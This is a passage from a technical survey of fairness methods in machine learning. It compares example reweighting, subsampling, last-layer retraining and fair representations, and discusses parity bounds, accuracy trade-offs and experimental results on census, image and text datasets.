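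Changing the weights during training does not avoid the problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, cover all methods that do this, including *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) In linear regression, one step of training changes the parameters $\theta$ to

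$$\theta - \eta \sum_i q_i \,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $q_i$ the current weight of example $i$. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs $x_i$, and the weights only affect the proportions. If there are more parameters than examples and no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits every label. All weightings that bring the training error to zero therefore end at the same model.

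Zhai and colleagues extend this result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models. Their theorems assume extreme width and unlimited training time, so they describe a limit that real networks may not reach.

### Stopping early or regularising strongly

The simplest fix is to stop training while the weights still have an effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions at a similar pace and was making balanced progress by step 70. In their mathematical model, the weights change the order of learning but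 not the end point. Early stopping may also explain why weights helped so much in Jiang and Nachum's experiment with mislabelled digits, since they would have helped little if the network had memorised the wrong labels.

Regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, works by keeping margins from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored part of the weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. But the effect of a weight of 4, for example, then depends on the strength of the penalty. Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty has to be strong enough to stop the network from fitting its training data. If the training error still falls below some small $\varepsilon$, the model's outputs differ from those of ordinary training by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ at most.

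Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much depends on these choices. They compared methods on two image and two text datasets, with 50 random settings per method and five runs per setting. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Best settings | No early stopping, weak penalty | Minutes per epoch |
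|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% | 39 |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 66.4% | 33 |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 77.3% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 39 |

Reweighting beat ordinary training by 4.9 points at the best settings but by only 2.3 points without the two repairs. Almost all of group DRO's lead comes from one of the text datasets.

### Removing examples

*Subsampling* deletes records at random until all combinations of group and label are the size of the smallest one. Unlike weighting, this changes which examples lie near the boundary, and therefore the max-margin solution. A large group contains more extreme cases than a small one, and these can push the boundary towards the small group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups lowers the worst-group error of max-margin classifiers when extreme values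 are common enough.

Sagawa and colleagues used 3.4% of the CelebA training data this way. An overparameterized network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with weights on all the data. Average error was about 11% for both.

Discarding records to balance groups can still be a problem for smaller datasets. Balancing all four combinations of sex and income this way in Census Income would leave about 7,000 of its 48,842 records.

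### Changing the loss

Another repair replaces the exponential with a loss that falls more slowly, such as $m^{-\alpha}$ for large margins. A weight then rescales the margin:

$$w\,m^{-\alpha} = \left(\frac{m}{w^{1/\alpha}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

In the example with two applicants, a weight of 4 and $\alpha = 1$ put the cut-off at 1/3 for every slope, so longer training doesn't undo the weight. Zhai and colleagues describe this loss as a promising direction, along with losses that demand larger margins from smaller groups. With these margin losses, adding a constant to the scores affects only how fast the model learns, while multiplying the scores changes the final classifier.

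### Retraining only the last layer

A large network may have learned the right features but rely on the wrong ones in its last layer. *Deep feature reweighting* therefore freezes everything else and retrains that layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. In the figures collected in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 88.9% for group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. The ordinary network in that comparison reached 43.4%. But Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from ordinary training on the same dataset by tuning it for worst-group accuracy, so comparisons with an untuned network overstate the gain from retraining the last layer.

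Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined reports that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups in both sets. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced. The last layer had not reached the max-margin boundary even after ten times the usual number of steps, so the limit in the theorems is far from ordinary practice in this setting.

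Weights still work in a last layer when the held-out examples outnumber its inputs, but they have to be larger than usual. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight that equalises the error rates of two classes, assuming a squared loss and bell-shaped features:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

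Here $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rare and the common class, and $\delta$ is the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per input, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. If the class averages are also four standard deviations apart, the theory predicts an error of 5.5% with a weight of 7 and 9.1% with subsampling. Once $\delta$ reaches $2\pi_+$, no finite weight equalises the two classes' errors.

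### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Balancing the groups does not always matter. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned image and text models on datasets of fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included none from that source. The best predictor of how much balance mattered was how far apart the pretrained model already placed the two groups in its representation. If it barely separates them, training on one group also works for the other.

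Even where weights help, the details of training matter. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which fine-tunes language models with changing group weights, recommends a fairly strong penalty on large parameters. It also recommends ordinary training for the first epoch, because early losses are a poor guide to which groups are hard. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) weights individual examples rather than demographic groups. Weights computed from raw gradients made the fine-tuned model worse, but weights that accounted for the optimiser's actual steps improved it.

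### Rare cells give noisy estimates

Even a weight that keeps its effect can't add information. The *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average of the same precision, if all records vary equally. With the reweighing weights, the ten job applicants are worth $10^2/12.1 = 8.3$ applicants.

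The loss is much larger when a cell is rare. Suppose that an employer accepted 10 of 1,000 women, and 30% of all applicants. Reweighing gives each accepted woman a weight of 30 and each rejected woman about 0.71, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000^2}{10 \times 30^2 + 990 \times 0.71^2} \approx 105.$$

The classifier still learns about successful women from only ten people. If five of them have a degree, the estimated share with a degree is 50%, with a standard error of 16 points. A clerical error in one of their records counts thirty times.

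Taking the square root of each weight raises the effective sample size to about 790, but the weighted base rate for women becomes 6% instead of 30%. Subsampling discards more information than weighting. On CelebA, giving the four cells equal total weight produces an effective sample size of about 20,200, while subsampling keeps 5,548 photographs. Both methods use the same 1,387 photographs of blond men.

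### When nobody recorded the groups

Computing these weights directly requires a column for the sensitive attribute. Without one, the usual substitute is to use a first model's mistakes to guess which examples belong to neglected groups. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the examples the first one misclassified appear several times. Other methods retrain only the last layer and give more weight to examples on which the network was unsure. In a single run on the Waterbirds dataset, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% by rebalancing on automatically detected examples, although the detector flagged about twice as many images as it should have.

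Such methods assume that the mistakes indicate neglected groups. If wrong labels cause the mistakes instead, giving them extra weight reinforces the bias, as also happens with Lahoti and colleagues' adversary.

If some records have group labels, they can help to estimate the missing ones. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) clusters the images and gives each cluster the most common known group among its members. With only 5% of the labels known, this reduced unfairness on coloured digits but was less reliable on more complex images.

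Group labels are most valuable for choosing between models. Every method in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, including those that train without group labels, used them in the validation set to pick the settings and the stopping point. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Balancing the classes, which needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2% worst-group accuracy, better than the 74.1% of Just Train Twice. Collecting the sensitive attribute for a validation set is therefore a better first step than guessing it for the whole training set. A validation set with 400 positively labelled people in each group is large enough to measure each group's true positive rate to within about 5 points.

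## What each approach guarantees on new people, and what parity costs

A small parity gap in the training data doesn't guarantee a small gap on new people. What a method can guarantee for them depends on what it makes independent of the sensitive attribute. A fair representation makes the whole encoding independent of it, while reweighing does this only for the label, and only in the weighted data.

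### An encoding covers every classifier

Suppose that $Z$ is independent of $A$, so every code is equally common among men and women. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that a classifier accepts someone with code $z$. Its acceptance rate in group $a$ is

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=a) = \sum_z P(Z=z \mid A=a)\,h(z) = \sum_z P(Z=z)\,h(z),$$

which is the same for both groups. The label doesn't appear in this argument and $h$ can be anything, so it covers every classifier for every task.

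If $Z$ is only approximately independent of $A$, the parity gap of any classifier that uses only $Z$ is at most the best possible adversary's score. That score is half the sum, over all codes, of the absolute difference between the two groups' shares of people assigned to each code.

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, point out that this bound barely constrains the ratio of acceptance rates, which matters for the 80% rule. Suppose that 1% of men and 0.1% of women have a certain code. A classifier that accepts only people with that code has a parity gap of 0.9 points, but it accepts women at a tenth of the men's rate. To guarantee a minimum ratio, the encoder has to limit how unevenly the groups are split within each code. If the groups are equally large and neither makes up more than a share $\eta$ of the people with any code, every classifier's ratio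 is at least $(1-\eta)/\eta$. For every classifier to meet the 80% rule, neither sex can make up more than about 56% of the people with any code.

### Weights leave part of the gap

Reweighing gives men and women the same weighted base rate, but new applicants arrive without weights. Suppose that training goes well and the classifier has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in both groups. Weighting doesn't affect these rates, because everyone with the same sex and outcome has the same weight. If $b_a$ is the base rate of group $a$ among new people, the classifier accepts

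$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) = \text{TPR}\cdot b_a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-b_a)$$

of that group, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$\text{parity gap} = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,(b_1-b_0).$$

With a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and the base rates of the ten job applicants, the gap is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$:

| | Base rate, weighted | Accepted, weighted | Base rate, new people | Accepted, new people |
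|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 56% | 80% | 68% |
| Women | 60% | 56% | 40% | 44% |

The classifier has perfect parity on the weighted data but a 24-point gap on new people. A more accurate classifier leaves a larger gap, and one with no errors would reproduce the full 40 points.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) proves that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds never has a larger parity gap than the labels do. *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) has a chapter on this titled "Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes". A rough check is possible using the error rates that Zhang and colleagues reported for their adversarial classifier on Census Income. With base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, nearly equalizing the odds would have cut the parity gap from about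 18 points to about 10.

Reweighing doesn't guarantee equal error rates either, so the actual gap can be smaller or larger than the formula gives. Naive Bayes with the weights reached parity on the ten applicants only because its error rates were unequal, with a false positive among the women and a false negative among the men.

### Who has to do what

McNamara and colleagues describe a market in which a credit bureau encodes the records, a bank trains on the encodings, and a government authority checks the bureau's work. The bureau doesn't need to know who repaid their loans, because the parity guarantee doesn't involve the label. The bank can keep its repayment records private, and it has an incentive to predict them well because nobody has altered them.

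In return, the bureau must encode every new applicant before the bank can decide. If the encoder breaks, or the bureau replaces it with a different one, the bank's classifier stops working properly. Reweighting avoids this dependence because the weights are used only during training.

With weights, however, the bank sees the original features, including proxies for the protected attribute, so weights help if it wants to treat people fairly but don't stop it from discriminating. Among the ten applicants, an employer could train on the weighted data and then reject everyone who applied for an education job, all of whom are women.

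Weights that balance one label can also unbalance another. Ethnicity and sex are unrelated in the table of applicants, where three of the five men and three of the five women are native. After reweighing for the hiring outcome, native applicants make up 45% of the men's total weight and 73% of the women's. Anyone who trained a model to predict ethnicity with these weights would start with a 28-point gap between men and women that wasn't in the original data.

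### The least that parity can cost

Parity has a minimum price in accuracy when the groups' base rates differ, as Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove in a few lines. Let $r_a$ be the share of group $a$ that a classifier accepts, and $\text{err}_a$ the share of the group for whom its prediction differs from the label. A classifier without errors would accept exactly the share $b_a$. Each error adds or removes one acceptance, so

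$$|r_a - b_a| \le \text{err}_a.$$

Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate $r$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\text{err}_0 + \text{err}_1 \;\ge\; |r-b_0| + |r-b_1| \;\ge\; |b_1-b_0|,$$

because the distance from $b_0$ to $b_1$ by way of $r$ is at least the direct distance. So the two error rates sum to at least the base-rate difference, and at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more.

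For base rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the errors sum to at least 0.4. With equally large groups, the average error is therefore at least 0.2. Several classifiers reach this minimum, and they divide the errors differently:

| Everyone's acceptance rate | What the classifier gets wrong | Men's error | Women's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Rejects two accepted men | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | Rejects one accepted man, accepts one rejected woman | 20% | 20% |
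| 80% | Accepts two rejected women | 0% | 40% |

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If only 10% of the applicants were women, the classifier in the last row would still be wrong about 40% of the women, but about only 4% of all applicants.

The paper is about representations, but its proof doesn't use one, so the bound applies equally to a classifier trained on encodings, on altered labels or on weighted records. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, objected that the results "are not really about representation learning" and that Menon and Williamson had already quantified the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

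A classifier can make fewer errors than this only if it leaves part of the gap open. The same argument, with different acceptance rates for the two groups, gives

$$\text{err}_0 + \text{err}_1 \;\ge\; |b_1-b_0| - \text{parity gap}.$$

If a weighted classifier leaves a gap of 24 points, the lower bound on error is 0.16 instead of 0.4. Adjusting the weights until the gap is zero, as Jiang and Nachum's loop does, raises the bound to 0.4 again. When reweighting appears to lose less accuracy than a fair representation, the first thing to check is whether it also left a larger gap.

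### A linear trade-off

Kamiran and Calders had worked out the price for a perfect classifier eight years earlier, by counting errors. The cheapest way to narrow the gap never rejects a woman with a positive label or accepts a man with a negative one. It uses only two kinds of error:

- accepting a woman with a negative label, which narrows the gap by $1/n_0$;
- rejecting a man with a positive label, which narrows it by $1/n_1$.

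Each error lowers accuracy by $1/n$, so it is cheapest to make them all in the smaller group. The loss of accuracy is then

$$\frac{\min(n_0,n_1)}{n} \times \text{reduction in the gap}.$$

If the total number of acceptances has to stay the same, the classifier must make equally many errors of each kind, and the loss becomes

$$2\,\frac{n_0}{n}\,\frac{n_1}{n} \times \text{reduction in the gap}.$$

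For equal groups and a gap of 0.4, both formulas give 0.2, the same average loss as Zhao and Gordon's bound. The first formula also follows from their bound if each group's error is weighted by its size. Naive Bayes with the reweighing weights reached parity with two errors among the ten applicants, the fewest possible with parity.

On Census Income, where a third of the people are women and the gap is 19.45 points, a perfect classifier would lose 6.4 points of accuracy to reach parity, or 8.6 points if the number of acceptances is fixed. Massaging flips 8.6% of the labels for the same reason: this is the smallest share that must change to close the gap while keeping the number of positives fixed.

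### What real classifiers pay

Real classifiers lose less accuracy than a perfect one would when their predictions are changed to reach parity, because some of those predictions were already wrong. If a classifier is 86% accurate, changing one of its predictions at random introduces an error 86% of the time and corrects one 14% of the time. The change therefore adds 0.72 errors on average, compared with one for a perfect classifier. Kamiran and Calders prove that an imperfect classifier's loss is the perfect classifier's loss multiplied by $2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$.

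A classifier that gives scores can lose less accuracy by changing the predictions it is least sure of. In Kamiran and Calders's tests on Census Income, using separate cut-offs for men and women lost considerably less accuracy than changing predictions at random, with all three kinds of classifier they tried. The cut-offs require knowing each new person's sex, so Kamiran and Calders treat them as a theoretical best case, not as a method to use.

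Preferential sampling, a preprocessing method, lowered a decision tree's accuracy on Census Income by 1.75 points. Randomly changing the tree's predictions to narrow the gap in acceptance rates between groups by the same amount would have lowered accuracy by about 3.1 points, or 4.2 if the number of acceptances had to stay the same.

Zhao and Gordon measured the price for adversarial training on the same dataset. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income, attached an adversary to its last hidden layer, and raised the weight on the adversary step by step. The last column is the minimum that their bound allows for the measured gap, with base rates of 31.0% and 11.3%:

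| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Parity gap | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Even without an adversary, the errors sum to 0.275, which is more than the 0.197 that full parity requires, so the bound did not force this network to become less accurate. A weight of 5 closed five sixths of the gap and raised overall error by less than one point. A weight of 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely narrowed the gap further. That extra error came from a failure of the training and was not required by parity.

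The bound is therefore most useful where classifiers are already accurate and base rates are far apart. Elsewhere it is too loose to predict how much parity will reduce accuracy, so one has to measure the loss.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the unpredictability of the labels, the distance between the groups' representations, and the difference between the best decision rules for the two groups. Adversarial training reduces only the distance between representations. On Census Income it hardly changed the difference in error rates, which was 0.115 without an adversary and between 0.106 and 0.116 with one.

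### If the labels are wrong

These losses of accuracy are all measured against the recorded labels. Suppose the employer should have accepted the woman in row 7 and rejected the man in row 4. Then both sexes have a true base rate of 60%, and Zhao and Gordon's minimum is zero. The classifier that accepts three people of each sex makes no mistakes, and the one that matched every recorded label makes two, so the apparent 20-point loss of accuracy under parity comes from errors in the records.

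The 24-point gap that remains on new people after reweighing reflects part of a real difference if the groups' true base rates differ, but if those rates are equal, it is bias that reweighing did not remove.

Kamiran and Calders concede that judging methods by accuracy is debatable when the labels are biased. They do it anyway, because any other measure would need assumptions about whose labels are wrong, and would then favour methods that share those assumptions. Chouldechova and Roth point out that people who have to defend a correction face a loss of accuracy that is visible at once, while the gain depends on believing that the world recorded in the data should not be copied. Testing on held-out records can't settle whether it should, since they come from the same employer.

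In other cases the labels are correct, and the law requires parity even though it makes predictions less accurate. Kamiran and Calders give the example of car insurance. Men have more accidents, so an insurer that ignores sex predicts claims less well. The European Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less.

### Asking for equal error rates instead

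Equalized odds and equal opportunity avoid the bound, because they allow perfect predictions whatever the base rates.

Madras and colleagues' encoder aims for equalized odds by showing the adversary the label. Zhao and colleagues use two adversaries instead, one for people with positive labels and one for people with negative labels. Training solves

$$\min_{g,h}\ \max_{h',h''}\ \ \text{BER}\big(h(Z), Y\big) - \lambda\Big[\text{BER}_{Y=0}\big(h'(Z), A\big) + \text{BER}_{Y=1}\big(h''(Z), A\big)\Big],$$

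where $g$ is the encoder that produces $Z$, $h$ predicts the label, and $h'$ and $h''$ are the adversaries. BER is the balanced error rate again, although Zhao and colleagues add the two error rates without halving the sum. Using it for the label as well gives positive and negative cases equal importance, however rare one of them is.

If the codes are equally distributed in both groups for each label, every classifier trained on $Z$ satisfies equalized odds. The minimum in Zhao and Gordon's bound then falls to zero. Each group's error rate is

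$$\text{err}_a = \text{FPR} + b_a\,(\text{FNR} - \text{FPR}),$$

where FNR, the false negative rate, is $1-\text{TPR}$. The two groups' error rates therefore differ by the base-rate difference times $|\text{FNR}-\text{FPR}|$. In the example with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, FNR and FPR are equal, so the classifier is wrong about 20% of the men and 20% of the women, even though their base rates are far apart.

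Zhao and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than existing methods achieve on balanced data. On an imbalanced dataset, only their method gave the groups equal error rates, but it lost accuracy.

A conditional encoder loses much of what distinguishes an encoder from weights, because its guarantee holds for only one label and it leaves a parity gap of the same form as the one after reweighing. But its guarantee still covers every classifier that someone might train for that label, and weights provide no such guarantee.

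Zhao and Gordon suggest combining the two approaches by weighting the records to equalize base rates while the encoder trains. Parity and accuracy would then no longer conflict in the weighted data. But new people would not be weighted, so a classifier that reached parity on them would still be subject to the original minimum error.

### The cost of mistrust

An encoder has to protect against every possible user, including those who would never discriminate. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) defines fair classification as finding one accurate classifier that is fair, whereas a fair representation requires all classifiers trained on it to be fair.

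In the earlier example with two tests, either score is harmless alone, but together they reveal everyone's sex. Suppose one employer needs the first score and another needs the second. If the encoder releases enough to recover both, a third employer could use them to reject every woman. To prevent this, the encoder must withhold information that one of the first two employers would have used fairly.

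McNamara and colleagues call this loss the *cost of mistrust*. They score a classifier by

$$R(\hat Y) = R_Y(\hat Y) - \lambda\,R_A(\hat Y),$$

where $R_Y$ is the cost of its errors as a prediction of the label, and $R_A$ is the cost of its errors if one reads its decisions as guesses about group membership. A low $R$ means that the decisions predict the label well and the group badly. The cost of mistrust is the best score possible on the encodings minus the best score possible on the original features.

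Replacing the original features with the encoder's codes can't reduce the lowest achievable error, because anyone with the original features could run the encoder. The lowest achievable error stays the same exactly when the best classifier on the original features makes the same decision for everyone who shares a code. An encoder that never gives two people the same code therefore doesn't raise this error, but it also hides none of the information in the original features.

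McNamara and colleagues also give an upper limit. If the chances of a positive label and of belonging to group 1 change by at most $l_Y$ and $l_A$ per unit of distance between records, then

$$\text{cost of mistrust} \le (l_Y + \lambda\,l_A) \times \text{average distance the encoder moves a record}.$$

With $l_Y = 0.1$, $l_A = 0.05$, $\lambda = 1$ and an average move of 0.5, the cost is at most 0.075. This limit holds even if the label isn't known in advance, as long as someone can justify a value for $l_Y$. In experiments on Census Income and on criminal records from Florida, stronger hiding reduced the largest possible parity gap but moved the records further, which raised the limit on the cost. It also weakened the guarantee that similar people get similar decisions.

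McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, conclude that fair representations solve a different problem from fair classification. They are worth the loss in performance when someone must use the data but can't be trusted with the sensitive attribute. An employer who only wants its own classifier to be fair doesn't need that protection and loses less performance by training a fair classifier directly.

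### New populations and unknown tasks

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that the promise to every user and every task also has limits. The first is that parity can fail when the mix of applicants changes. For example, an encoder might give code 1 to half of the men and half of the women, and code 2 to everyone else. A vendor who accepts only code 1 then has no parity gap. But if another job attracts only men with code 1 and women with code 2, the same rule accepts every man and no woman who applies.

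Lechner and colleagues prove that any classifier that doesn't treat everyone alike violates parity on some population. So no encoder can guarantee parity for all future populations unless it gives everyone the same code. In practice, applicants differ between university programmes, bank branches and years.

This is a worst case, and one of their illustrations overstates it. In that example, an encoder is trained on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch has 80 applicants from one and 37 from the other. The difference in group sizes does not break parity by itself. If men and women at the branch have the same codes in the same proportions as in the training data, parity still holds on average. The guarantee fails only when the mix of people within a group changes.

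Reweighting is vulnerable to the same kind of change. If a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, their selection rates differ by 24 points when the base rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The gap falls to 6 points if the base rates become 0.7 and 0.6, and rises to 42 if they become 0.9 and 0.2. Certified encoders such as *FARE* have the same problem, because each certificate covers only one population.

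The second result holds even if the population never changes. Suppose there are two different tasks, with true labels $f$ and $g$, and the groups' base rates differ for at least one of them. Lechner and colleagues prove that no encoding can both allow perfect predictions for the two tasks and ensure that every classifier on it satisfies equalized odds for both. The formula for the gap after reweighing gives a short proof if each group has people with both labels in each task.

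1. The perfect predictor of $g$ is one of the classifiers on the encoding, so it must satisfy equalized odds for $f$. Its parity gap is therefore $k$ times the base-rate gap of $f$, where $k$ is its TPR minus its FPR as a predictor of $f$.
2. By the same argument with the tasks swapped, the base-rate gap of $f$ is $k'$ times that of $g$.
3. The base-rate gap of $f$ is therefore $k\,k'$ times itself, so either it is zero or $k\,k' = 1$.
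4. Both $k$ and $k'$ lie between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 only if the two tasks have identical or exactly opposite labels.

An encoder for unknown tasks can thus promise parity, as long as the population stays the same, but it can't promise equalized odds for accurate classifiers. Removing all information about sex from an encoding doesn't make it fair by every measure. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, call the belief that it does a common misunderstanding. Suppose that $Z$ is 1 for half of the men and half of the women, and 0 for the others, and that the qualified people are the men with $Z=1$ and the women with $Z=0$. A classifier that accepts everyone with $Z=1$ has no parity gap, but it accepts every qualified man and no qualified woman.

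In this example $Z$ is useless for predicting who is qualified, and Shen and colleagues show that this makes the unfairness possible. They measure how far the groups' codes differ, and how far the codes fall short of separating positive from negative labels. The gaps in parity, in true and false positive rates, and in several measures of calibration (whether a score means the same thing in each group) have upper limits proportional to these two quantities, so the gaps are small when both quantities are. When base rates differ, the two quantities can't both be zero.

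An encoder's owner can't measure the second quantity for a label nobody has collected yet. Shen and colleagues therefore train the encoder to keep as much general information as possible while hiding the group. On tabular data, images and faces, this made predictions fairer for tasks the encoder wasn't trained on.

Fair representations are meant to be reused across tasks, but Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, observe that many recent papers mainly evaluate an encoder on the one task that guided its training. This rewards encoders that keep only the information that task needs. Such an encoder has lost its main advantage over reweighting, since it too serves a single label, and it must still process every new applicant.

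## Experiments that compare the two approaches

The bounds in the previous section describe worst cases, so they don't show how the methods compare on ordinary data. Several research groups have compared them in experiments since 2011, and the results depend heavily on the dataset and on how carefully each method was tuned.

### Massaging, sampling and reweighing on census data

Kamiran and Calders prepared the training data in five ways: massaging with each of two rankers, reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling. On each version they trained five learners (naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers with one, three and seven neighbours). They used the default settings of Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, and measured accuracy and the parity gap on unaltered test records.

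On Census Income, the combinations with high accuracy and a small gap mostly used massaging or preferential sampling. Reweighing and uniform sampling did worse, but still reasonably well. Preferential sampling cut the decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32 and lowered its accuracy by 1.75 points. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, so the tree lost nearly a fifth of its accuracy advantage over that baseline.

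This result is weak evidence for altering records, because preferential sampling only deletes and duplicates records. Its advantage over reweighing probably comes from the ranker, which massaging also uses. Reweighing gives every accepted woman the same extra weight, including women whom any classifier would accept. Preferential sampling and massaging use the ranker to make the whole correction near the decision boundary, where a small change is more likely to change a prediction.

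Kamiran and Calders also compared their methods with two that modify the learner. Their best combinations clearly beat a set of modified naive Bayes classifiers and roughly matched a modified decision tree. The comparison somewhat favours their own methods, because they chose the best from many combinations. They considered only one binary sensitive attribute at a time. They did not test encodings, because Zemel and colleagues published theirs later.

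### Weights against erasure on tweets and biographies

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compared weights with methods that hide the sensitive attribute. Their target was equal opportunity, so in a task with two labels their weights balance only the people with a positive label:

$$w(a,1) = \frac{N_1}{2\,N_{a,1}}, \qquad w(a,0) = 1,$$

where $N_1$ is the number of positive records and $N_{a,1}$ is the number of those in group $a$. Among the ten job applicants, an accepted woman gets a weight of $6/(2 \times 2) = 1.5$ and an accepted man $6/(2 \times 4) = 0.75$, as with reweighing. Rejected applicants keep a weight of 1. The weighted base rates are then 50% for women and 75% for men, so a gap remains in the weighted labels, which equal opportunity allows.

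The argument for these weights starts from the logistic loss, which for a positive record is $-\log \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted chance of a positive label. Its average over a group's positive records is therefore a rough proxy for minus the logarithm of that group's true positive rate. The weights give the two groups' averages equal influence on training, but training minimises their sum, so it can still leave one group much worse off.

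With more than two labels, Han and colleagues apply the same rule to every label, so that $w(a,y) = N_y/(G\,N_{a,y})$ for $G$ groups. They tested it on two tasks:

- **Tweets.** The task is to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad. The sensitive attribute is race, inferred from whether the tweet resembles African American or Standard American English. The 100,000 training tweets have an artificial skew: 80% of the happy ones resemble African American English and 80% of the sad ones resemble Standard American English. The test tweets have no such skew.
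- **Biographies.** The task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has, using *Bias in Bios*, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The skew is natural and is the same in the test data. Only 1,127 of the 12,316 nurses in the training data are men, so the rule gives a male nurse a weight of 5.5 and a female nurse 0.55.

They also tried a much more drastic reweighting, which makes all 56 combinations of profession and gender count equally. The training data include 88 female rappers and 42,130 male professors, so each of those rappers counts as much as about 479 of the professors.

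Only a small network on top of a fixed language model was trained. The table shows averages over five runs. The gap is the root mean square, over the classes, of the difference in true positive rates between the groups, which gives large differences more influence. Training time is relative to the unmodified model, which took 35 seconds to train on the tweets and 16 minutes on the biographies.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Gap | Time | Biographies: accuracy | Gap | Time |
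|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.6% | 31.0 | 1.0 | 82.3% | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| INLP | 68.5% | 33.8 | 14.0 | 70.5% | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 22.2 | 36.1 | 81.1% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Three adversaries | 74.5% | 18.5 | 109.4 | 81.1% | 12.6 | 2.4 |
| Equal-opportunity weights | 74.0% | 21.5 | 1.0 | 75.7% | 13.9 | not given |
| Weights balancing all combinations | same | same | same | 74.7% | 7.4 | 1.0 |
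| Down-sampling for equal opportunity | 71.9% | 23.2 | 0.5 | 79.4% | 9.7 | 0.3 |

(Han and colleagues' main table gives a time of 0.8 for their method on the tweets, which seems to be the average of weighting and down-sampling.)

On the tweets, weights did about as well as one adversary in a small fraction of the time. The adversary trained for 60 epochs in every epoch of the main network, which increased the time from 35 seconds to about 21 minutes. INLP, the repeated linear projection, left a larger gap than no correction, but its gap varied by 3.9 points between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that it didn't help.

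The weights also raised accuracy on the tweets, which is unusual for a fairness method. This happened because a model trained on the skewed tweets learns to use dialect as evidence of mood, but the two are unrelated in the test tweets. On the biographies, gender still helps predict profession in the test data, so every method that reduced the gap lost accuracy.

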